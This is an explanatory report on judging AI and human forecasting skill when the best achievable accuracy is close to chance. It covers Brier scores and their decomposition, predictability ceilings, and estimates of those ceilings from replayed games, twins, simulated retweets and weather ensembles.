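# Recognizing forecasting skill in AI when the best achievable accuracy is close to chance

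## Chance, skill and the best possible score

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a future event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 30% chance that a government falls before spring. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades. Bookmakers' odds imply probabilities, as do prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event occurs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make such forecasts too, and several organizations run regular contests that compare the models with people.

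These forecasts are hard to grade because some events are more predictable than others. Some are close to coin tosses even for a forecaster who makes perfect use of everything knowable beforehand. A record barely better than guessing on such events may mean that the forecaster has little skill, or that little could be known beforehand.

AI systems now score about as well as top human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. People disagree on whether much room remains above that level. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander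 on AI Superforecasting*, finds Alexander too ready to extrapolate.

### Why counting correct calls misleads

Accuracy, the obvious measure of a forecaster, is hard to interpret without knowing the domain. It is the share of calls that were right, with any forecast above 50% treated as a "yes" and any below as a "no". *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 55% accuracy. That is a striking success for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise or fall, but a very poor result for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions and masses of the sun and planets.

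When an event is rare, by contrast, forecasters can be highly accurate without any skill. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams predicted how the lives of American children and their families would turn out, including whether a family would be evicted. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Anyone who predicted "no eviction" for every family would have been right about 94% of the time.

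Accuracy also ignores how confident a forecast was. Forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as correct if the event happens and wrong if it does not, although a person who acted on the 99% forecast might have staked far more on it.

### The Brier score

Forecasters therefore prefer scores that depend on the probability itself. The most common one, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone gives 70% to an event that happens, and 20% and 60% to two that do not, the squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their average, about 0.163. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

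Some authors add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every Brier score. *Calibration in Context* (2026) does this, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 on its scale. All Brier scores below use the scale where that forecast scores 0.25.

The Brier score has a property that the share of correct calls lacks: forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

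p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on the event's true probability p. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for forecasting q instead of p, and it is zero only when q equals p. For an event with a true probability of 60%, the average score (lower is better) is 0.24 for a forecast of 60%, 0.28 for 80% and 0.40 for 100%, though all three forecasts amount to the same "yes" call and would be right equally often. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when forecasting the true probability gives a better average score than any other forecast.

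### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits into separate parts, and the algebra is short. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has a version that goes as follows. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability p, and let q now be the frequency with which the events in a group happened. The group's average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Now let b be the base rate, the frequency of the event across all the forecasts together. Averaged over the groups, q(1 − q) equals b(1 − b) minus the average squared distance between q and b. So the whole score is

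Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average of (p − q)², the squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. A well-calibrated forecaster has almost no miscalibration, because the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the average of (q − b)², which is large when the event's frequency differs widely between the forecaster's groups. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events. Older papers call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that statisticians agree on what the parts mean but not on the best way to calculate them from a finite set of forecasts.

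For example, someone makes 50 forecasts of 30%, and 20% of those events happen. They make another 50 forecasts of 70%, and 60% of those happen. The base rate is 40%, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecasts in each group are ten points higher than the event rate, which adds 0.01 of miscalibration. The event rate in each group is 20 points from the base rate, which subtracts 0.04. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.21.

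A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without any skill. In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves and colleagues point out that New York City has about 121 days of rain or snow a year, so a person who forecasts a 33% chance every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Their Brier score equals the uncertainty term, about 0.22. Because always forecasting the base rate takes no skill, it is a natural baseline for measuring forecasters. To beat it, a forecaster's discrimination must exceed their miscalibration, a condition that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states in different terms.

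Goel and colleagues also studied a real case near chance. Over 19,633 Major League Baseball games, they compared the Las Vegas betting market with a baseline that gave the home team a 54% chance of winning every game. The square root of the Brier score was 0.49 for the market and 0.50 for the baseline. The uncertainty was 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.248. The market's discrimination subtracted about 0.008 and its miscalibration added back 0.0004, for a Brier score of roughly 0.241. Nevada gamblers bet more than $500 million on baseball in 2008 alone, yet the market's Brier score was only about 0.008 better than that of a rule that ignores which teams are playing.

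Those figures alone don't show whether the market forecast poorly or nearly as well as anyone could. Telling which requires an estimate of the best possible score.

### Irreducible error, learning error and the ceiling

Every forecast rests on an information set, which is everything the forecaster is allowed to know when making it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people observationally identical if they look exactly alike in a given information set. Two children with the same answers to every survey question are observationally identical, even if one has a troubled home that the survey missed. A forecaster who has only the survey cannot tell them apart, so the best forecast for either child is the average outcome among all children with those answers. For a yes/no event that average is a probability,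 so the "true probability" of even a one-time event can be defined as how often it would occur among all the cases that look the same to the forecaster.

The error then has two sources. Individual outcomes scatter around the group average, and the forecaster may also get the group average wrong. Lundberg and colleagues call the error from scatter irreducible error and the error from a wrong average learning error, and they show that the expected squared error is exactly the sum of the two. For yes/no questions the sum is the formula for the expected Brier score again, averaged over all the questions:

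expected Brier score = average of p(1 − p) + average of (q − p)²

Here p is the true probability given the information set and q is the forecast. Irreducible error is the average of p(1 − p), which no forecaster can reduce without changing the information set. Learning error is the average of (q − p)², which a better method or more training cases would reduce. In Murphy's decomposition, learning error combines the forecaster's miscalibration with the discrimination that the information allowed but the forecaster missed.

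The predictability ceiling is the best expected score that any forecaster could reach on a set of questions with the information available. Because lower Brier scores are better, the ceiling is the lowest achievable expected Brier score, which equals the irreducible error. A higher ceiling therefore means a lower Brier score is achievable.

### Questions between 40% and 60%

Even a perfect forecaster may score only slightly better than chance. Suppose the true probabilities for a set of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. On average they lie five points from 50%, so a forecaster who knows every one of them and always picks the more likely outcome is right 55% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.25 minus the variance of the true probabilities. For an even spread of width 0.2, the variance is 0.2² ÷ 12, or about 0.0033, so the score is about 0.2467. That is the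 best expected score possible with the same information, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

The perfect forecaster's score is 1.3% of the way from 0.25 to 0. Researchers often report this fraction as the Brier skill score or held-out R² (the share of the variation in unseen cases that a prediction explains). For these questions, no one could expect an R² above 0.013, and a reader who did not know that limit would probably dismiss such a result as noise.

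A more informative measure puts the ceiling in place of perfection:

fraction of the available gain = (baseline score − forecaster's score) ÷ (baseline score − best achievable score)

Fudenberg and colleagues call this fraction completeness. It is 0% for the baseline and 100% for a forecaster at the ceiling. The table shows completeness for five forecasters on the 40%-to-60% questions, with a constant 50% forecast as the baseline.

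| Forecaster | Correct calls | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Fraction of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Knows only which side of 50% is likelier; says 45% or 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 75% |
| Knows every true probability and states it | 55% | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.2467 | 100% |
| Knows every true probability but doubles its distance from 50% | 55% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.2500 | 0% |
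| Knows only which side of 50% is likelier; says 30% or 70% | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.2700 | −600% |

Four of the five forecasters are right equally often, but their scores range from the best possible to far worse than a constant 50%. The forecaster who doubles the distances from 50% ranks the questions perfectly but scores no better than a constant 50%, because overconfidence cancels the entire gain. When the available gain is this small, ordinary overconfidence is enough to make a forecaster with real knowledge score below that baseline.

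The fraction works the same way on real data. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to type strings of eight imaginary coin flips that would pass for random, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Some prediction is possible because people are bad at faking randomness. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the better of two published psychological models scored 0.2492, and the best achievable score was about 0.2441. The model made less than half a percent of the improvement needed to reach a perfect score of zero, but 14% of the achievable improvement, which still leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

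The fraction is useful for deciding what to do next. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, argues that if a model is far below the ceiling, the next step is to look for new models that use the same inputs, but if it is already near the ceiling, only new variables will help. For an AI forecaster, the corresponding choice is between improving its training or reasoning and giving it access to better sources.

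### What moves the ceiling

The best possible score depends on the set of questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, good forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points on sports and by about 0.13 on Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical. Forecasters achieved these gains, so each is a rough lower bound on what is possible on its questions. The gains differ partly because sports leagues use salary caps and other measures to keep games close, while many political questions have a nearly certain answer.

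The available gain can also vary within one sport. Goel and colleagues looked separately at the 37% of professional football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The baseline's typical error in predicting the final point difference rose from 14.5 points to 15.1, while the error of the two betting markets stayed at about 13. These games therefore offered more room to improve on the baseline.

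The time horizon matters as much. Yan and Rahal (2025) note in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that a person's vote in the coming election is easier to forecast than their vote three elections from now. One child in the study by Lundberg and colleagues, whom they call Charles, shows how later events can make a forecast wrong. The forecasters had to predict his school grades at fifteen from data up to age nine. He attended an online school and mostly did well, but in the one term that counted he was working from the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother sent him back upstairs. No survey taken when he was nine could have recorded where he would be working at fifteen, but a forecast made at the start of that term might have taken it into account.

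The best possible score also depends on the information available to forecasters, which is the factor most likely to change while the questions stay the same. Suppose a new data source for the 40%-to-60% questions moves each true probability up or down by 20 points, with equal chance. The probabilities now lie between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The best possible share of correct calls rises from 55% to 70%, and the best Brier score drops from 0.2467 to 0.2067. A forecaster who ignores the new source and keeps giving the old probabilities still scores 0.2467. That used to be the full possible improvement over always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, but it is now only about 8% of it.

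Fudenberg and colleagues measured a shift of this kind in their coin-flip data. The best possible score is 0.2464 for forecasters who know only how many of the first seven flips were heads, and 0.2441 for those who also know the order of the flips.

More information does not guarantee better forecasts, however. Lundberg and colleagues distinguish between adding cases, which reduces learning error but not irreducible error, and adding features (facts about each case), which reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Learning error can increase because the number of possible combinations of features grows so fast that hardly any two cases look alike. The survey in their study had 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases. The best possible score can therefore rise while the best forecaster anyone manages to build gets no better, or gets worse.

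### How much irreducible error is really irreducible

In a short article in *Nature Computational Science*, Yan and Rahal argue that a fixed division into reducible and irreducible error misdescribes fields where data and methods are improving quickly. They say much of the error that researchers call "irreducible" is error that nobody has removed yet.

They divide the removable part by its source. Some error arises because researchers measured the outcome badly, some because they measured the inputs badly or left important ones out, and some because the model misses the real relationship between inputs and outcome. The error that would remain after perfect measurement and a perfect model is inherent randomness, which they call aleatoric error. Hennessey, one of the children Lundberg and colleagues interviewed, illustrates the problem with inputs. When asked at age nine how close she felt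 to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest answer available, as did many children with much milder troubles. Her grades turned out far below the prediction. The error was irreducible with that survey, but a question with one more answer choice might have removed some of it.

Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know how close a field has come to the final limit, because aleatoric error cannot be observed separately from other error and no one can foresee what data people will be able to collect. For example, epigenetic data, which describe chemical changes that affect how genes work, only recently became practical to collect. Yan and Rahal therefore recommend making only tentative claims about how predictable something is, and only relative to current data and technology.

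The argument is sound against anyone who calls an outcome unpredictable whatever information is available. It is weaker against the ceiling as defined here, which is always relative to a stated information set. Lundberg and colleagues had already said that irreducible error falls if the task changes, so on this point the two papers differ more in wording than in substance. With a fixed information set and enough repeated cases, the ceiling can be measured. The coin-flip experiment did this, with each of the 128 possible openings coming up about 164 times on average.

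They differ mainly in what they expect. Yan and Rahal think that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to remain the norm for forecasts from long-running surveys, partly because events like Charles's term in the basement fall after the last measurement. The impossibility of knowing the final limit favors neither expectation, because a great deal of the error could turn out to be removable, or very little.

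*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a richer kind of data would remove, and both from the randomness that would remain even if the forecaster knew the process behind the data. In this report's terms, more of the same data reduces learning error, and a richer kind raises the ceiling. A forecasting system that has stopped improving as its training set grows may have no more of the first kind of uncertainty to remove while much of the second remains, so a plateau alone is weak evidence that a limit on prediction is near.

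## Estimating the ceiling when events can be repeated

The most direct way to estimate the predictability ceiling is to repeat the same situation and count how often the outcomes differ. If a situation always turns out the same way, a forecaster who understood it perfectly would always be right. The more often the outcomes differ, the more error even a perfect forecaster must make. This method doesn't require a forecasting system, so there is no need to guess why a system has stopped improving.

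### The disagreement rule

Suppose an event has a true probability p and the situation plays out twice, independently. The outcomes disagree if the event happens only the first time, which has probability p(1 − p), or only the second time, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore 2p(1 − p). A perfect forecaster, who says p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), exactly half as much. Because this holds for every case, it also holds for the average over many cases with different probabilities:

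best expected Brier score = share of pairs that disagree ÷ 2

If 44% of the pairs disagree, the best expected score is 0.22. No one needs to know the true probability of any single case.

Two outcomes from different, randomly chosen cases disagree with probability 2b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. A baseline that always forecasts b has an expected Brier score of half that. The highest possible R² is one minus the ratio of the disagreement rate for pairs from the same case to the rate for pairs from different cases. If the base rate is 50% and pairs from the same case disagree 44% of the time, this is 1 − 0.44 ÷ 0.50, or 0.12.

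If we treat the share of "yes" outcomes in each case's runs as the true probability p and then average p(1 − p), the events look too predictable. This is because each probability is estimated from the same outcomes it is supposed to predict. With N runs per case, the result is too low by a fraction 1/N. With two runs, the share can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the result in the example is 0.11 instead of 0.22. Counting disagreements among all pairs of runs removes the bias.

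The rule needs many pairs when the best achievable accuracy is near chance. With 1,000 pairs and 44% disagreement, the estimated best score of 0.22 has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.008, while the available gain over a constant 50% forecast is 0.03. For the questions with true probabilities between 40% and 60%, pairs disagree 49.3% of the time rather than 50%. It would take about 22,500 pairs for that difference to reach two standard errors.

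The result is the ceiling for a forecaster who knows everything the runs have in common at the start. A forecaster who knows less has a lower ceiling. The runs must also be independent from then on. If something that happens after the forecast affects both runs, they will agree too often, and the event will look more predictable than it was.

### Outcomes that are quantities

For an outcome that is a number, such as a song's sales, variance takes the place of disagreement. The best forecast for a case is its average over many runs, and the expected squared error of that forecast is the variance among runs of the same case. So

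highest possible R² = 1 − (variance within cases ÷ variance of all outcomes)

With two runs per case, the variance within cases is half the average squared difference between the runs. The highest possible R² equals the correlation between the first and second runs, which is often the easiest way to calculate it.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, use the same ratio to separate luck from lasting qualities such as talent or appeal. The highest possible R² is 0 if success depends only on luck, because outcomes then vary as much within a case as across all cases, and 1 if success depends only on lasting qualities, because repeated runs of a case then always have the same outcome.

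### Songs and retweets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website, MusicLab, where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of listeners, so the experiment amounted to eight runs of one market.

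Different songs became popular in different worlds. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Market shares differed more between worlds when visitors could see the download counts, and more still when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. A chance early lead attracted more downloads, which made the lead larger. Even someone who knew the songs and the audience perfectly could not have reliably predicted the winner.

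Researchers cannot rerun Twitter in this way, so Martin and colleagues simulated it. They studied retweet cascades, the chains of reposts that start from one user's message. Their network had 7 million users, with a few very well-connected people and many with few connections, as on Twitter. In each round, everyone who had just received a message passed it to each of their contacts with a fixed probability. A message's appeal was the average number of new people each recipient passed it to. The researchers simulated 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of appeal, or 8 billion in all. They then calculated the R² of a forecaster who knew the starting user and the message's exact appeal.

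When all messages had the same appeal, set to match the average size of real cascades, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, it dropped to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each message's appeal exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because more variation produces more highly contagious messages, whose cascades differ most in size from run to run. Errors in the forecaster's estimate of appeal also lowered the limit. For identical messages with an appeal of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%.

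The same researchers trained models on 852 million real tweets from February 2015 to predict the number of retweets. The best R² was 0.48, on the tweets for which they had complete information. That is about half of the achievable R² if the limit is 0.93, and 80% of it if the limit is 0.60. Which limit is closer to the truth depends on how much the appeal of real tweets varies, which nobody can observe directly.

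Martin and colleagues think the real limit is not far above their results. They point out that the average number of retweets a user had received in the past predicted almost as well as all their data together. But the same would happen if all their data missed the same important influence. The simulation is better evidence because it shows that large errors can remain even when the forecaster has all the relevant information, but it relies on a much simplified model of how people share messages.

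### Twins and genetic risk

Identical twins are natural repeats because they start life with nearly the same DNA and usually grow up in the same home. Suppose 10% of people develop a disease, and the identical twin of someone who has it also develops it 30% of the time. Then only one twin develops the disease in 2 × 0.10 × 0.70, or 14%, of pairs. The best possible Brier score for someone who knows everything the twins share is half that, 0.07, compared with 0.09 for always forecasting the base rate, so their highest possible R² is 0.22.

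This limit is too high for a forecaster who has only a DNA test, because twins share a childhood as well as genes. Researchers therefore compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who also share a home but are genetically no more alike than other siblings. The comparison gives an estimate of heritability, the share of the variation among people that comes from genetic differences.

Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, worked out how accurately a genetic test could predict a disease of a given heritability. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops the disease has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If non-genetic influences also matter, even a test that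 captures every genetic influence cannot reach an AUC of 1.

The calculation assumes that everyone has an underlying liability to the disease, that liability follows a bell curve, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold T become ill. *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence* uses the resulting approximation:

maximum AUC ≈ Φ( (i − v)h² ÷ √(h²[(1 − h²i(i − T)) + (1 − h²v(v − T))]) )

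Here h² is the heritability, i and v are the average liabilities of people with and without the disease, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The numerator is the gap between the two groups' average genetic scores. The denominator measures how widely scores vary within the groups, and so how much they overlap.

*Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence* reports heritability estimates from twin studies of 0.27 for breast cancer, 0.55 for coronary artery disease and 0.72 for type 2 diabetes. If each disease affected 10% of people, the formula would give maximum AUCs of about 0.78, 0.89 and 0.93. If a disease with a heritability of 0.27 affected 1% of people instead, its maximum AUC would rise to about 0.86. But AUC measures only how well a test ranks people, and most people with high scores for a disease that rare would still never get it.

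These limits apply to a test that reads all the relevant DNA. Existing tests use only the genetic variants that large studies have linked to a disease, and these account for only part of its heritability. Putting that smaller share into the formula gives the ceiling for current tests. Better genetic data could close the gap between the two ceilings, but exceeding the higher one would require other information, such as a person's age, diet or smoking habits.

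### Replayed games of Freeciv

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a leading contest for AI forecasters, has built a set of simulated worlds that it can replay. One is Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations compete for cities, territory and technology. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had the computer play eight games with five civilizations each and saved each game at turn 60. They then continued each saved game 1,000 times, up to turn 210, with different random numbers. They estimated an event's true probability as the share of continuations in which it happened, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

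The researchers gave 24 AI models a written report on each game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast events between turns 90 and 210. Because the replays supplied the true probability q, they could score each forecast f as (f − q)², which is the learning error without luck. An earlier version by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, played each game to the end only once. Nine selected models had Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313 in that version, but with one outcome per game, there was no way to tell how much of the error was irreducible.

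The replays show that the models did badly on the Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Their average learning error was 0.141, and the best model's was 0.103. A baseline that used the frequency of similar events in the other games had an error of 0.074. The researchers had chosen the 750 questions so that the true probabilities were spread evenly, which implies an irreducible error of about 0.18. The best possible score on the ordinary Brier scale was therefore about 0.18, well below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, but the best AI model scored about 0.29.

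The replays can also measure how much new information raises the ceiling. In one test, the researchers told the models a true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked the same question again. The new true probability is how often the event happened among the continuations where that fact was true. A forecaster who knew the original probabilities perfectly but ignored the new fact would have had a learning error of 0.015, so the fact raised the ceiling by 0.015 Brier points. With the fact, the models' learning error was 0.119, and on average they did no better than if they had kept their first forecasts. They usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

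Some of the gap between the models and the ceiling may come from how the models were tested. The continuations start from the complete saved game, while the models saw only a summary of about 4,900 tokens (word fragments). If the summary left out something important, no forecaster could have eliminated part of the measured learning error using the summary alone. The researchers also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

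The failure was also specific to that game. In Micropolis, a city simulator that the researchers replayed in the same way, 17 of the 24 models beat the baseline on the comparable questions.

Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, so Freeciv's ceiling is weak evidence about the ceiling for elections or wars. The models' mistakes in Freeciv may generalize better than their scores. They set the upper end of their ranges too low. At the longest horizon, 56% of outcomes exceeded the level that at most 25% should have exceeded. Lee and colleagues found the same fault when models forecast historical measles cases in the United States.

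### When a model supplies the repeats

Because the real atmosphere can't be rerun, weather centers run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The closer together the forecasts stay, the more predictable the weather looks. The familiar limit of about two weeks for detailed weather forecasts came from this kind of reasoning. In 1966 Charney and colleagues found that small errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate, as Vonich and Hakim recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025).

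This method measures how predictable the model is. It gives the right answer for the atmosphere only if the real weather behaves like one more run of the model.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

Meteorologists can test that condition. Averaging an ensemble cancels most of the random differences between runs, called the noise, and leaves what the runs have in common, called the signal. If the real weather behaves like one more run, the average should correlate with the real weather about as well as it does with a single run left out of the average. For the winter climate of the North Atlantic, the average has often correlated better with the real weather than with the left-out run. *A Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Science* (Scaife and Smith, 2018) reviews the evidence for this paradox.

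If a model has the right signal but makes it too weak, its ensemble can contain a good forecast even though the spread of the runs suggests that none is possible. Suppose ocean temperatures push the winter winds one way or the other, and the model gets the timing right but only a fifth of the strength. Noise hides the weak push in any single run, so the runs hardly resemble one another and the winter looks unpredictable. Averaging 100 runs removes most of the noise, and the weak signal that remains rises and falls with the real one.

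A ceiling estimated from a model's own forecasts can be far too low. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) studied predictions of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects Europe's winters. It estimated a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.73 in the observations and 0.21 in the model, so the highest possible R² is about 0.75 for the real oscillation and 0.04 for the model's version. For forecasts years ahead, *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* found that models underestimate the predictable signal by a factor of about ten.

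Researchers still dispute how much of the paradox is real. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of nearly 40 researchers who could not agree on an explanation. Possible explanations included models being too coarse or responding too weakly to conditions in the tropics. A few extreme winters account for most of the effect, and it does not appear in the middle decades of the twentieth century.

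A larger sample further weakens the case for the paradox. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, tested a model from the European weather center on forecasts about two to six weeks ahead. They divided the ensemble average's correlation with reality by its correlation with the model's own runs. For forecasts from 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020, the ratio was about 1.5, both across all four seasons and for the winter dates alone. That would mean that the real oscillation had more than twice the predictable share of variance that the model implied. With 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, the ratio was about 1, as it should be for a faithful model. The higher ratio could come from the small sample, or the paradox could be confined to recent decades. The test also provides little evidence about forecasts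 for whole seasons or decades, where much of the evidence for the paradox comes from.

However the dispute is resolved, a ceiling based on a model's own spread can be too high or too low. If actual forecasts reliably beat the ceiling, it is too low. Similarly, when a language model is asked one question many times, the variation in its answers shows how consistent the model is, but that variation may not match how uncertain the event is.

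### Machine-learning forecasts beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and ran it again with those changes. They repeated this many times for each of 732 start times in 2020. Every forecast improved, and error at ten days fell by an average of 86%. In 61 forecasts that they adjusted over 32 days, some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

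The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim conclude that a model can forecast the real weather a month ahead from some starting conditions. The traditional view of the two-week limit implies that no such starting conditions exist.

But the researchers used the outcome to choose the starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The changes may also have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the measurements. To check, Vonich and Hakim ran another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted starting conditions. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but the gap still suggests that much of the gain came from compensating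 for GraphCast's faults.

Machine-learning models may also be too stable to reveal the limits of predicting the atmosphere. In the standard theory of the butterfly effect, tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow very quickly at small scales and then spread to large ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that machine-learning weather models lack this effect because their training data leave out small, fast movements of the air.

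They showed this with a simplified mathematical system in which the true rate of error growth is known. They trained an AI model only on the system's slow variables, at long time steps, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. It also forecast those variables far better than a model trained on complete data. Estimating the limit from the first model's spread would have given a much too optimistic result. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, but its errors grew more like those in physics-based models.

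Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that errors grow slowly because small-scale disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. If so, the machine-learning models would be right about the large scales and the two-week limit would be too pessimistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' simplified system is a reason not to assume this, because the slow growth there was an artifact of the training data. That result does not settle the question for the atmosphere, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that physics-based models are an imperfect standard. Finding the better starting conditions before the weather happens would be much stronger evidence, but no one has yet done it.

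## Estimating the ceiling when each event happens once

Nobody can replay an election, a war or a bankruptcy to see how often it would turn out differently. With only one outcome per event, researchers can measure how often such events happen on average, but not how the true probability varies from one event to the next. The best possible score depends on that variation. The table shows three imaginary climates in which it rains on half of all days.

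| True probability of rain | Days with rain | Best possible Brier score | Best possible share of correct calls | Share of replayed days that would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% on half the days and 70% on the rest, in random order | 50% | 0.21 | 70% | 42% |
| 0% on half the days and 100% on the rest, in random order | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The weather records from all three climates would look like a series of coin flips, so no amount of data on past rain could distinguish the climates. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) makes this point with the two extreme cases. In its version of the climate of certainties, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time.

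### What outcomes can and cannot show

The example also shows a problem with the usual definition of a "true probability" as how often the event occurs among all cases that look the same to the forecaster. If the forecaster knows enough about each case, no two cases look the same, so there is no group in which to count how often the event occurs. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) instead simulate outcomes from a forecaster's probabilities and check whether a given set of tests can tell them from the real outcomes. If no test in the set can, the forecaster is "outcome indistinguishable" with respect to those tests.

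In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The board might see only patients' files with real or simulated outcomes. It might also see the program's predictions, run the program on other patients, or read its code. Each added kind of access makes the audit harder to pass. But if the days on which it will rain are already determined, in a pattern too complicated for any of the tests to guess, a forecast of 50% every day will pass them all, even though every true probability is 0% or 100%. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the approach from yes/no events to richer outcomes, but its guarantee also covers only tests specified in advance.

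Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, calculated how wide a range for a single event's probability must be, on average, to contain the true value, say, 90% of the time, whatever process generated the data. If no two events look exactly alike, such a range must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. When every event has a true probability of 50%, her formula gives an average width of at least 90 percentage points, however many events there are. Someone who ignored the data could do as well by answering "0% to 100%" nine times out of ten and giving no range the tenth time.

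When all the events in a record look different, outcomes alone can never prove that some of the error is irreducible, because the record is consistent with a world in which every outcome was certain. To estimate the ceiling on accuracy, researchers must assume something about the process that produces the events, for example that similar events have similar probabilities.

### Why comparisons prove more

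Testing one forecaster in isolation is also hard. Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Alvaro Sandroni that an algorithm with no knowledge of the true probabilities can pass any test that a forecaster who knows them is certain to pass. Comparing two forecasters is more informative. If one forecaster says 50% every day and another gets reliably better Brier scores on new days, the 50% forecasts cannot be the true probabilities.

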